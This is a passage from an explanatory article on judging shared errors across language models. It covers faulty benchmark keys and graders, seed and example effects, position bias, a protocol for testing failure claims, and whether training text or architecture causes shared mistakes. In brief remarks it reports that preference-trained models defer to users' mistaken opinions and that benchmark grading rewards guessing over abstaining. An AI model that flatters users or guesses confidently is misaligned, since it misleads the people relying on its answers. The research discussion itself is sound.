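where P is the chance that a model matches the key, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance rises or falls from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They fitted each question once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged it if d = 0 fitted better. Among the 200 most strongly flagged questions, leaving out matters of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the keys to be wrong.

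A real shared error can produce the same curve as a wrong answer key. Weak models may guess at random while strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. The method flagged six GPQA Diamond questions that seemed to fit this description. Land and Bikel assumed that the keys for these questions were right because experts had checked them. To control for a wrong key, a person or program therefore has to work out the answer independently. Changing the key to match the strong models' answers would count their shared errors as correct.

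### Failures that survived correction

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, re-checked samples from 15 older benchmarks. They read every question that at least one leading model of the time got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys, and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. Bad questions and keys caused 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to.

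Some errors were real mistakes by the models. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of attendees don't show up. She invited 16 friends and gift bags cost $2 each, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24. Ten models from seven companies answered 18, which is the result of reducing the number of bags by a quarter twice.

Vendrow and colleagues tested two other patterns on new questions. The first came from a question about a historical passage: "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Several models worked out that the blockade came first and then gave it as their answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 new passages and asked the models about each one twice, swapping the order of the two events in the question. A model that always chose the first event mentioned would be wrong half the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini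 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small were wrong on more than 85% of the 100 questions. Guessing would have produced fewer errors, so these models must have been using the passage but answering the opposite question.

The second pattern was rounding up unnecessarily. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737 buses, and rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that 737 has few divisors, so they generated division problems with whole-number answers between 3 and 300. The model made this error on 20% of the problems whose answer was prime, and less often when the answer had more divisors. The study's models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models still make either error.

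Changing a test can also introduce new faults. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced the wrong options in 4,000 questions with city names, which should make the right answer obvious. Small models still failed 30 of the questions. The replacement caused 21 of these failures, for example by adding cities to a question that asked which option was *not* something. Wrong answer keys caused only three. Similarly, *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and two other models often added new flaws to questions when asked to fix the existing ones.

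### Faults in grading

Grading software usually marks a reply wrong if it cannot find an answer in it. A model that hedges or runs out of space will then appear to fail the same kinds of question repeatedly. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave Qwen2.5-7B school mathematics problems with a limit of 256 tokens per reply. The limit cut off 55% of the replies, and the model scored 51.0%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 90.3%. To control for this effect, researchers can count unreadable replies separately and repeat the analysis without the affected questions.

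When one model grades everything, its mistakes look like failures of the models it grades. For example, if it wrongly rejects answers written as fractions, every model that writes fractions will seem to share an error. The usual control is a second judge that isn't one of the models under test and doesn't see the first judge's marks. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), a study of how to fix failing AI agents, GPT-6 Sol relabelled 1,085 cases in this way. The study then recalculated its results 2,000 times, changing labels at random as often as the labellers had disagreed. One main estimate changed little, from 9.6 to 9.9, but another fell from 64.5 to 34.8. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so people or programs should also check a sample.

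### Shared seeds and shared examples

Ali's main experiments tested a common interpretation of errors. Under this interpretation, when several questions depend on the same fact or skill, a model without it should get them all wrong. Its answers to such questions should therefore tend to be right or wrong together. Ali calls this tendency cross-question structure.

The data form a correctness matrix with one column for each question and one row for each pass through the test, meaning one run on every question. Each cell contains 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so if it tends to answer two questions correctly on the same passes, the cause must be something the questions shared on those passes, such as random numbers or part of the prompt.

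With 100 passes, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.1 between pairs of questions, enough to hide a weak correlation. Ali therefore examined all pairs at once by calculating the eigenvalues of the table of correlations. An eigenvalue measures how strongly the results for a group of questions vary together. If every pair among n questions has a correlation of κ, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)κ. For 173 questions, a correlation of only 0.05 gives 9.6, compared with 1 for unrelated questions.

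In a limited number of passes, chance spreads the eigenvalues of unrelated questions around 1, up to roughly

(1 + √(questions/passes))².

For 173 questions and 100 passes, this limit is 5.36. Ali took a larger eigenvalue as evidence of structure and checked the result against 1,000 simulated tables of independent answers. The calculation included only questions that the model got right on 5% to 95% of passes.

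In 12 experiments, every answer had its own random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. These experiments used five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, three benchmarks, and 30 to 100 passes. None produced an eigenvalue above the limit. Ali then ran three experiments in which all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a set of five worked examples, and structure appeared each time. The table shows these three experiments and two of the 12 for comparison.

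| Model and set-up | Limit for unrelated questions | Largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 5.36 | 4.97 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 2.74 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one seed per pass | 2.69 | 10.00 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one set of examples per pass | 3.86 | 4.77 | 2 |
| Llama-3-8B, one set of examples per pass | 6.89 | 11.31 | 2 |

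A shared seed gives every question the same random numbers. If the draw on one pass favours "B", it favours "B" on every question, so the questions whose correct answer is "B" tend to be answered correctly together. This doesn't show in the total score, because gains on one letter offset losses on the others. Giving each answer its own seed removes the pattern.

Shared examples had different effects on the two models. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters in the examples, so a pass with many "C" examples produced more "C" answers. Qwen2.5-7B didn't copy the letters, but two passes that shared an example agreed more than two that didn't. Drawing new examples for every answer would remove this effect. Using one fixed set would also stop the passes from differing, but any bias from those examples would appear in every run and look like a property of the model.

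These results don't mean that the models' other errors were random. The calculation excluded any question that a model got wrong on every pass, because the result never varied, so the method cannot detect the stable biases that repeated runs reveal. It also often misses common factors that affect only a few questions. When Ali simulated one that affected nine questions, the method detected it at most a quarter of the time, even at the greatest strength tried.

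### Option rotation and 24 models

Ali next replaced the passes with 24 models from ten families, with 0.5 to 22 billion parameters, and gave them 500 MMLU questions. This comparison needs a different null model because strong models get most questions right and weak ones get most wrong, which makes the questions correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. Ali therefore used curves like Land and Bikel's to simulate models that differed in a single skill and could guess.

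With the options in their original order, the second-largest eigenvalue was 49.9, higher than in at least 99% of the simulations. This could have come from a group of questions that needed the same missing knowledge, or from a preference for certain answer letters. To test this, Ali rotated the options, moving each one along by one, two or three letters. Missing knowledge should affect the same questions after the rotation, whereas a letter preference should make a question whose correct answer moved from B to C behave like the questions whose answer was originally C. The pattern followed the letter (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16).

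Much of the effect came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. It did well when the correct answer was A and worse than random guessing otherwise. Removing it reduced the second eigenvalue from 49.9 to 35.0, within the range expected from a single skill, while removing any other model changed it by less than 3. A smaller excess remained in other eigenvalues. A single very weak model can create a pattern that seems to belong to the whole group.

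Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses has at most a (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, chance of passing, whatever letter it prefers. Under this rule, the second eigenvalue was no longer unusual. The third and fourth were still slightly high, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the null model, and between 0.017 and 0.057 after a correction.

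This remainder depended largely on near-duplicates, such as successive releases of one model, which don't count as independent evidence. Ali had listed four groups of such models before running the test. Keeping only one model from each group made the remainder disappear in all 24 combinations, but removing five other models at random never did. The pairs that mattered most were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

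Land and Bikel screened for near-duplicates by excluding models until no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. This catches undisclosed copies, but in a study of shared errors it could also remove the pairs the study is meant to examine. Grouping models by their known history, as Ali did, avoids this problem.

Only 1.3% of the 48,000 replies were unreadable, but they affected 217 of the 500 questions. When Ali dropped those questions, the remaining excess was no longer significant, but it barely changed when Ali instead replaced the unreadable replies with estimates. Dropping the questions also made any excess harder to detect because fewer questions remained.

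Ali's study shows that questions can be missed together without any shared gap in knowledge, but it does not show that such gaps are rare. If the models had a second skill half as important as the first, the test would have detected it only about a fifth of the time. The models were small and are now well out of date, and Ali chose several of the analyses after seeing the data. The matrix records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it cannot show whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

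### Separating position from content

Rotation requires new runs. The LLM Nominal Response Model, which Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, introduced, instead estimates position preferences from existing answers. It adapts a 1972 method for analysing human exams and predicts which option a model will choose, not just whether it will be right. The probability of an option is proportional to

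exp[(1 − G) × s × (aθ + c + δ) + G × ρ].

- θ is the model's ability.
- a and c belong to the option. c is its basic attraction, and a is how that attraction changes with ability.
- δ is the model's preference for the position of the option, such as first or last.
- s is sharpness, meaning how strongly the model concentrates its probability on its favourite option.
- G is the weight on guessing, which grows when the question is hard for the model, and ρ is the model's preference for each position when it guesses.

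The formula can separate these effects because it holds a model's position preference constant across questions and an option's attraction constant across models. If one model chooses the third option on thousands of unrelated questions, the fit attributes this to δ. If many models choose the third option on only one question, the fit attributes it to that option's a and c.

Suppose a question has two options, the right one with a = 1 and c = 0, and a tempting wrong one with a = 0 and c = 1. Ignoring guessing and setting s to 1, a model with an ability of 0 and no position preference will favour the wrong option by e¹, or 2.7 to 1. If the model has a preference of 1.5 for the first position, it will favour the right option by 1.6 to 1 when that option comes first, and the wrong option by 12 to 1 when the order is swapped. A test that used only the first order would make the model appear to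 know the answer, while one that used only the second would greatly exaggerate how tempting the wrong option is.

Fei and colleagues fitted the formula to 189 models and 31,554 questions, then used it to predict answers they had held back. It predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the original 1972 method. Removing the position preference lowered accuracy only to 70.6%, so position had little effect on average, although it can matter a lot for a particular model, such as Llama-3.2-1B.

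Fei and colleagues also ranked models by ability using only which wrong options they chose, and this ranking correlated at 0.94 with the one based on all the data. Models of similar ability therefore tend to choose similar wrong options, and any comparison of shared errors should account for this. But the formula, like a baseline that corrects for tempting options, would treat a misconception shared by all the models as a property of the question.

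Some preferences for particular options come from how people write tests. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that correct options tend to be concepts that appear more often in text than the wrong options, and that always choosing the most common option scored up to 9% above random guessing. Models that favour common terms would share errors wherever a wrong option was the most common. Changing the order of the options can't remove this preference, because it depends on their content.

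The method of Fei and colleagues uses first-token probabilities with reasoning turned off, whereas most current models reason before they answer. It also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Rotation has neither limitation, so it is the better check on a single claimed failure, while the formula is more useful for screening a large collection of existing results.

### A protocol for claiming a systematic failure

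Someone who believes they have found a systematic failure can check it in this order:

1. Write down the failure pattern: the kind of error, the conditions in which it should occur and, if possible, the exact wrong answer.
2. Work out the correct answers by hand or with a program, and discard ambiguous questions.
3. Read the raw replies, and count unreadable or cut-off ones separately.
4. Run each question many times, with a new session and a new seed for every run.
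5. Change what shouldn't matter, such as names, wording, worked examples and the order of the options.
6. Have a second grader mark a sample without seeing the first grader's marks. If the claim covers several models, keep only one from each group of near-duplicates.
7. Calculate how often the error would occur by chance, and test control questions that lack the supposed trigger.
8. Write new questions, record the predicted wrong answer to each, and only then run them.

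Suppose a current model answers 18 to the gift-bag problem. The tester hypothesizes that when a problem explains why a quantity has already been reduced, the model reduces it again. The answer key is correct, because 16 × 0.75 × $2 is $24, and "per invited guest" rules out the other reading. The replies are complete, and the model answers 18 in 27 of 30 new sessions. It still answers 18 when Christina is renamed Omar and the gift bags are replaced with chairs. When the explanation about absent guests is removed, it answers 24, so it can do the arithmetic. The answers are plain numbers that a program can mark, and with one model there are no duplicates to remove.

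The tester has still examined only one problem, and chose the hypothesis to fit it. In the last step, the tester writes 20 new problems with different quantities and settings. In one, a caterer makes 0.8 meals per registered guest because one guest in five doesn't come. With 50 registered guests and meals at $10 each, the correct answer is $400. The tester records a prediction of $320, which comes from reducing the total for absent guests a second time. The tester also writes 20 control problems that leave out the explanation for the lower rate, and records the answer that a second reduction would give for each.

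Suppose the model gives the predicted wrong answer on 14 of the 20 new problems and on 1 of the 20 controls. If that answer were equally likely on both sets, a split at least this uneven in the predicted direction would occur about once in 50,000 tries. If the model instead got 14 of the new problems wrong but never gave the predicted answer, it would still have trouble with such problems, but the tester's explanation would be wrong. The teachers made the same kind of mistake when their rule for the simulated pupil failed on 21 + 39.

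## What do shared errors say about training data and architecture?

When models from different companies give the same wrong answer, that alone can't establish that they learned it from the same web text, though people often conclude this. Similarly, if two pupils in the same class both write 52 − 38 = 26, one may have copied from the other, the same teacher may have misled them both, or each may have independently made a mistake that many children make. Their worksheets would look the same in every case. A few researchers have trained or compared models in ways that isolate the effect of the text or the architecture.

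### The common-cause argument

The argument from shared errors to training text has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several models give the same wrong answers more often than chance explains.
2. The test did not create the agreement.
3. The models learned from overlapping text.
4. Nothing else that the models have in common explains the agreement.
5. Therefore the text causes the shared errors.

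Large comparisons of models support the first premise, although the size of the effect depends on the baseline. Testers can check the second with corrected answer keys, rotated options and independent graders. The third is very likely, because large developers train on text from the public web, though few publish the details. The fourth is much harder to defend, because the models have a lot in common besides web text.

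The text itself can cause errors through the falsehoods it contains or through the facts it lacks. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how missing facts lead to errors. They considered facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. Let s be the share of training examples that are the only mention of a fact. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate after pretraining is at least

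s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, N is a billion and the model is well calibrated, it will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a sample are the only one of their kind, then about a fifth of new examples will be of kinds that the sample doesn't contain at all.

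Two models trained on the same text will lack many of the same facts, so they will fail on many of the same questions. But two models that guess evenly among 364 wrong dates will choose the same one only 0.3% of the time. A falsehood that appears throughout the text would lead both models to the same wrong answer. Failing on the same question is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than giving the same wrong answer, and it is even weaker evidence for any particular cause.

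### Rival explanations

Models may share an error because one learned it from text another wrote, rather than because both learned it from a common source on the web. A company may train on another company's outputs directly, or collect them from the web after they have spread there. Sadi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training on model-written text also makes models lose rare information, so it could create shared gaps as well as shared falsehoods.

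Shared errors could also come from post-training, because companies use similar methods. Preference training rewards answers that people are likely to approve of, whether or not they are true. Sadi and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to defer to a user's stated opinion. Two models could each learn to accept a user's mistake even if their training data had no text in common.

Kalai and colleagues argue that how developers grade models also encourages errors. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling models that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more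 than 90% confident.

This incentive explains why a model answers at all, but not which wrong answer it gives. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Three models from different companies also invented three different titles for his dissertation. Guessing reliably produces a shared answer only when the models have the same best guess and always give it. Rewarding guesses can therefore amplify a shared preference but not create one.

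Architecture can cause errors that no training text could prevent. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the previous two. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". In both cases, a trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If it predicts "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it will be wrong with probability 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second, or half of the time on average. Every trigram model would share this failure, even if its training text contained no errors.

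Current models have no such narrow window, but they do receive text as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives its own name as something like D/EEP/SEE/K, and when asked how many Ds the name contains, the model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Two other 2025 systems, Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made similar errors. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted one D. Tokenization therefore probably contributed to the error but did not make it unavoidable.

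Finally, the question itself may cause the shared error, either because it would mislead almost anyone or because it is practically impossible to answer, such as one that requires decrypting a message without the key.

### Why commercial models can't settle the matter

To show that a factor such as training data or architecture causes an error, a researcher needs two models that differ only in that factor. Commercial models don't provide such pairs. They usually differ in several ways at once, most of them secret, and any of the features they have in common could explain a shared error. Adding models from more companies doesn't solve this. If fifty models had the same six features in common, a researcher could estimate more precisely how often they agree, but still couldn't tell which of the six was responsible.

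| Possible cause | What to expect if it is responsible | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehoods in shared text | The same wrong answer wherever the text repeats the falsehood | One design, trained with and without the falsehood |
| Facts missing from shared text | Failures on the same questions, but varied wrong answers | One design, trained with and without the facts |
| Text from other models | Errors that resemble those of a particular earlier model | One design, trained on text with and without that model's outputs |
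| Similar post-training | An error that is rare before post-training | One model before and after post-training |
| Grading that rewards guessing | Fewer errors when abstaining earns more than a wrong answer | One model, post-trained under different scoring rules |
| Architecture | An error that persists whatever the text | Different designs, trained on the same text |
| The question itself | People make the same error | Human answers to the same questions |

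Several causes may also act together. For example, a falsehood that is common in the training data may make a wrong answer slightly more likely than the right one, and post-training may then make the model give the wrong answer consistently.

### The scripts study

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, used the common-cause argument to explain language models' errors about the world's writing systems. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it is written from right to left or used for religion. All four models are well behind today's best. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%.

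For each of the ten features, Fukui calculated how often each model answered "yes" for scripts that lack the feature. He subtracted the rate expected from a model whose answers did not depend on the script, then compared the results for each pair of models. The average rank correlation was 0.907, where 1 means that two models put the features in the same order. He concluded that the bias lies in the text all four models were trained on.

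The correlation has a problem like the one in Spiro's forecasting study, because Fukui subtracted the same number from both models' error rates. By his description, the expected rate depends only on how common the feature is. This invented example has two models with unrelated errors:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scripts with the feature (expected rate) | 10% | 40% | 70% |
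| Model 1's wrong "yes" rate | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Model 1's rate minus the expected rate | −5 | −30 | −68 |
| Model 2's wrong "yes" rate | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Model 2's rate minus the expected rate | −8 | −37 | −58 |

The models' error rates have a rank correlation of −0.5 before the subtraction and 1 after it. Any two fairly accurate models would tend to score highly on this measure, because their error rates are too small to change the result much. Fukui reports that the raw error rates were less strongly correlated, though he interprets the subtraction as removing a distortion. The figure of 0.907 is therefore poor evidence of a shared bias.

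All four models were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors were independent, their overall error rates would produce only 5 or 6 such cases. The questions were yes-or-no, so any two wrong answers to the same question must match, and the count shows only that the models failed on the same questions.

Of these 172 errors, 75 were about religion, and in all 75 the models answered "yes" while the answer key said "no". The models averaged 51.6% accuracy on religion. If each had independently been wrong on about 48% of the religion questions, all four would have been wrong on about 16 of them. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the 75 shared errors, but a general tendency to answer "yes" to this question would.

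The answer key is also doubtful. An AI model helped code the database of scripts that Fukui used as his key, and he acknowledges that "used for religion" is a matter of judgement. The key lists Mongolian and Manchu as non-religious scripts, although people used both to copy Buddhist scriptures. He therefore repeated the analysis without religion. The average correlation fell only to 0.87, but the same subtraction affects this figure.

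With religion excluded, 97 shared errors remained. Of these, 61 concerned pictographic origin, diacritics or writing direction, and Fukui accepts that these may also be hard to code. Some of the keyed answers look wrong. Arabic and hiragana are keyed as not using diacritics, for example, but Arabic can mark short vowels above and below its letters, and in hiragana two small strokes turn "ka" into "ga". If all four models answered that these scripts use diacritics, the simplest explanation is that the models are right.

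The study rules out one company's private data or instructions as the sole cause of an error that four companies' models share. But it doesn't rule out similar post-training, training on text from other models, or shared design features, since all four models are transformers as far as outsiders know. All four also received identical prompts with instructions to answer only "Yes" or "No", so a model that lacked the answer had to guess. Fukui could test for a tendency to say "yes" by asking the reverse question, such as whether people use a script only for secular purposes.

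His explanation is still plausible. Most web text about a little-known script may come from outsiders who emphasise its sacred uses, and models could learn a stereotype from it. To test this, researchers could count such descriptions for each script and check whether the counts predict the errors, or train models with and without the descriptions.

Fukui also links how models treat different scripts to conquest, which left some communities smaller and with less text on the web. His evidence concerns how many tokens models need to represent each script, not their wrong answers. In a sample of 45 scripts, the more cautious of his two 95% intervals for the indirect effect of imperial intervention ran from −0.04 to 0.67. Because this interval includes zero, he calls the evidence suggestive.

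### Consistent and random errors in training text

In a controlled experiment on how errors in training text affect a model, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, like the smaller-from-larger bug.

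Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution).

Half of the solutions in the training text are correct, so a model that only copies their frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the time. The largest models in this experiment had 86 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. They gave the correct solution 59.0% of the time when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when the errors followed one consistent rule.

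The second figure doesn't mean that the models favored the false rule, because that rule's solutions were slightly shorter on average. Shorter texts tend to get higher probability, since each extra token can only lower it. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%. He repeated the main experiments from four random starting points, and the results for the largest models varied by no more than about a percentage point.

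#### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the effect

Researchers usually compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which favours the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms. Suppose half of the solutions in the training data are correct and the other half are spread evenly over four kinds of error. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 12.5%. The correct solution then wins every comparison with 50/(50 + 12.5), or 80%, of the pair's combined probability, even though the model gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability.

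The table shows how much the choice of measure matters in Krestnikov's data. "Pair accuracy" is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the correct solution a higher average probability per token.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the text | Random errors: pair accuracy | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
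| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

For the largest models, the correct solution's lead over 50% is 9.0 points by the full measure, 27.6 points against the single error, and 37.4 points by pair accuracy. The pairwise measures exaggerate the effect by a factor of three to four. But the full measure is unreliable for the smallest models, which give a lot of probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the text. On a related set of problems with no errors in the text, the correct solution's share was 99.7% for the largest models but only 64.1% for the smallest.

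Krestnikov withdrew an earlier conclusion that depended on this exaggeration. He had argued that models favour correct answers more when the false alternative takes more information to describe. In the smallest models, going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. The full measure barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the rise in pair accuracy came from splitting the errors between two forms.

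#### When a model can predict the error

A second experiment tested whether the predictability of an error matters. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov varied how he chose which ones appeared in the text. In one version the choice was random, while in another it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern a model could learn. He used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems.

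| How the text chose the wrong solution | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5%–56.8% |
| By a fixed rule too complicated for the models to learn | 53.2%–56.1% |
| By two or three digits | 47.6%–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1%–44.7% |

The errors in the second row followed a pattern, but the models treated them as random, which suggests that a pattern matters only if a model can learn it. Even the lowest shares don't show that the models preferred the false answer. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct solution had 65.1% against the wrong solution that the one-digit rule selected. The rest of the loss came from other wrong solutions, perhaps because the models were less certain of the arithmetic. The different versions of the text also used different problems, so some may have been harder to learn than others.

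Models do not always learn a consistent false rule as readily as the correct one. In another experiment, Krestnikov used a consistent false rule that added the same number to the result of the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. Models with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. It remains unclear which kinds of false rules models learn as readily as correct ones.

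#### What this means for shared errors

The experiments support one step of the common-cause argument. If many people make unrelated mistakes about something, models trained on their writing may still tend towards the right answer. If they all repeat the same mistake, this tendency can disappear, and separately trained models can learn the same false answer. Models preferred the false rule more often as it became more common, in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions followed it and in 90% when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because the rule produces only one wrong solution to each problem.

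Krestnikov found a similar lack of preference with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had consistently replaced names, for example "France" with "Japan". But these models were all small, had no post-training and learned from text that was deliberately half wrong. The web does not contain a wrong answer for every right one, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions. The results show that consistent falsehoods in training text can cause shared errors, but not that they caused any particular error in a commercial model.

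### Different architectures trained on the same text

The reverse experiment keeps the training text fixed and changes the architecture. Sadi and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a family of state-space models. A transformer's attention mechanism can use every earlier token directly, while a state-space model carries forward a running summary of fixed size. Both families were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, and split it into tokens the same way. The researchers compared five pairs of similarly sized models, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the models had any post-training, so it can't explain what they have in common.

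The two largest models first answered 200 questions about obscure facts from memory. Each got only 3 right. Pythia gave 187 wrong answers and Mamba gave 195, and the rest were correct, garbled or abstentions. Both models answered 182 of the same questions wrongly, which is the smallest overlap possible with that many errors (187 + 195 − 200 = 182). The overlap is therefore no evidence that the text they were both trained on caused their failures.

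The test shows that both models had learned very few of these facts, and that changing the architecture didn't help. It can't show whether they lacked the same facts for the same reason, since almost any small model would fail on nearly all of these questions. The researchers also labelled the answers only as correct, wrong, abstaining or garbled, so the labels don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers.

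#### Planted falsehoods

A second test did find a difference. Sadi and colleagues took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version of each among unrelated true statements. They varied the length of the text and the position of the falsehood to make 666 items, and told the models to answer only from the text. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 items and the largest Mamba model on 566. Only Pythia repeated it on 90 items and only Mamba on 6, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

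| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehoods repeated by Pythia | Falsehoods repeated by Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 646 | 427 |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 650 | 566 |

The researchers left out the smallest pair because those models often couldn't find the relevant line in the text. They checked that this problem didn't explain the larger models' results. The largest Mamba answered correctly in 7 of 8 cases when the text contained the true version of a fact it didn't know. Mamba's greater knowledge didn't fully explain its resistance to the falsehoods either. On longer texts about facts that both of the largest models knew, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 264 of 279 items and Mamba on 210.

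Mamba's repetition rate fell more than Pythia's when the text was longer. The largest Mamba repeated the falsehood on 93.7% of items with nine lines and 76.3% of items with 31 lines, while Pythia's rate fell only from 99.7% to 95.5%. Four transformers from other developers repeated it on at least 98.8% of the longer items.

The common-cause argument can go wrong by attributing a shared error to training data alone. Suppose transformers from four companies all repeat a false statement from the prompt, and the result isn't an accident of the test. The models have read much of the same text, which could explain the error. But the comparison of Pythia and Mamba suggests that the text isn't the whole explanation, because the architecture also contributes.

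The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two families also differ in other design features and in training settings. Mamba's 1.4-billion-parameter version repeated 186 falsehoods and its 2.8-billion version 566, a puzzling difference that is much larger than the gap between the two families' largest models. Something besides architecture and text therefore has a large effect. And since the models were told to answer from the text, repeating the falsehood was arguably the correct response, which makes Mamba's lower rate partly a failure to follow instructions.

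### ARC-AGI-3 and permanent limits

People sometimes go further and infer from a shared failure that language models are incapable of a task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games without instructions, shows the danger of this inference. Players have to work out what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

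That May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described three errors that appeared in both companies' models:

- They noticed what an action did but didn't work out how it fitted into the game. Opus 4.7 saw that one action turned a bucket and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to turn the bucket before pouring.
- They mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout.
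- They won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed one level on the false theory that clicking teleported its character, then kept using the theory on the next level, where it failed.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* suggested that the findings would encourage critics who think language models match patterns without real understanding. If two rival companies' models fail in the same three ways, the cause might seem to be something basic to how such models work.

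There were already reasons for doubt in May. ARC Prize had AI tools search the records of 160 games for errors, and a person then checked the findings. But nobody had predicted the three errors or calculated how often they would appear in any losing player's records. The categories also hid differences between the models, which failed on the same games for partly different reasons. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 often thought of the right idea but didn't act on it.

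The test software caused some of the failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record of a game grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

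Scores also rose quickly without these settings. The table shows results for the standard setup. The November scores come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
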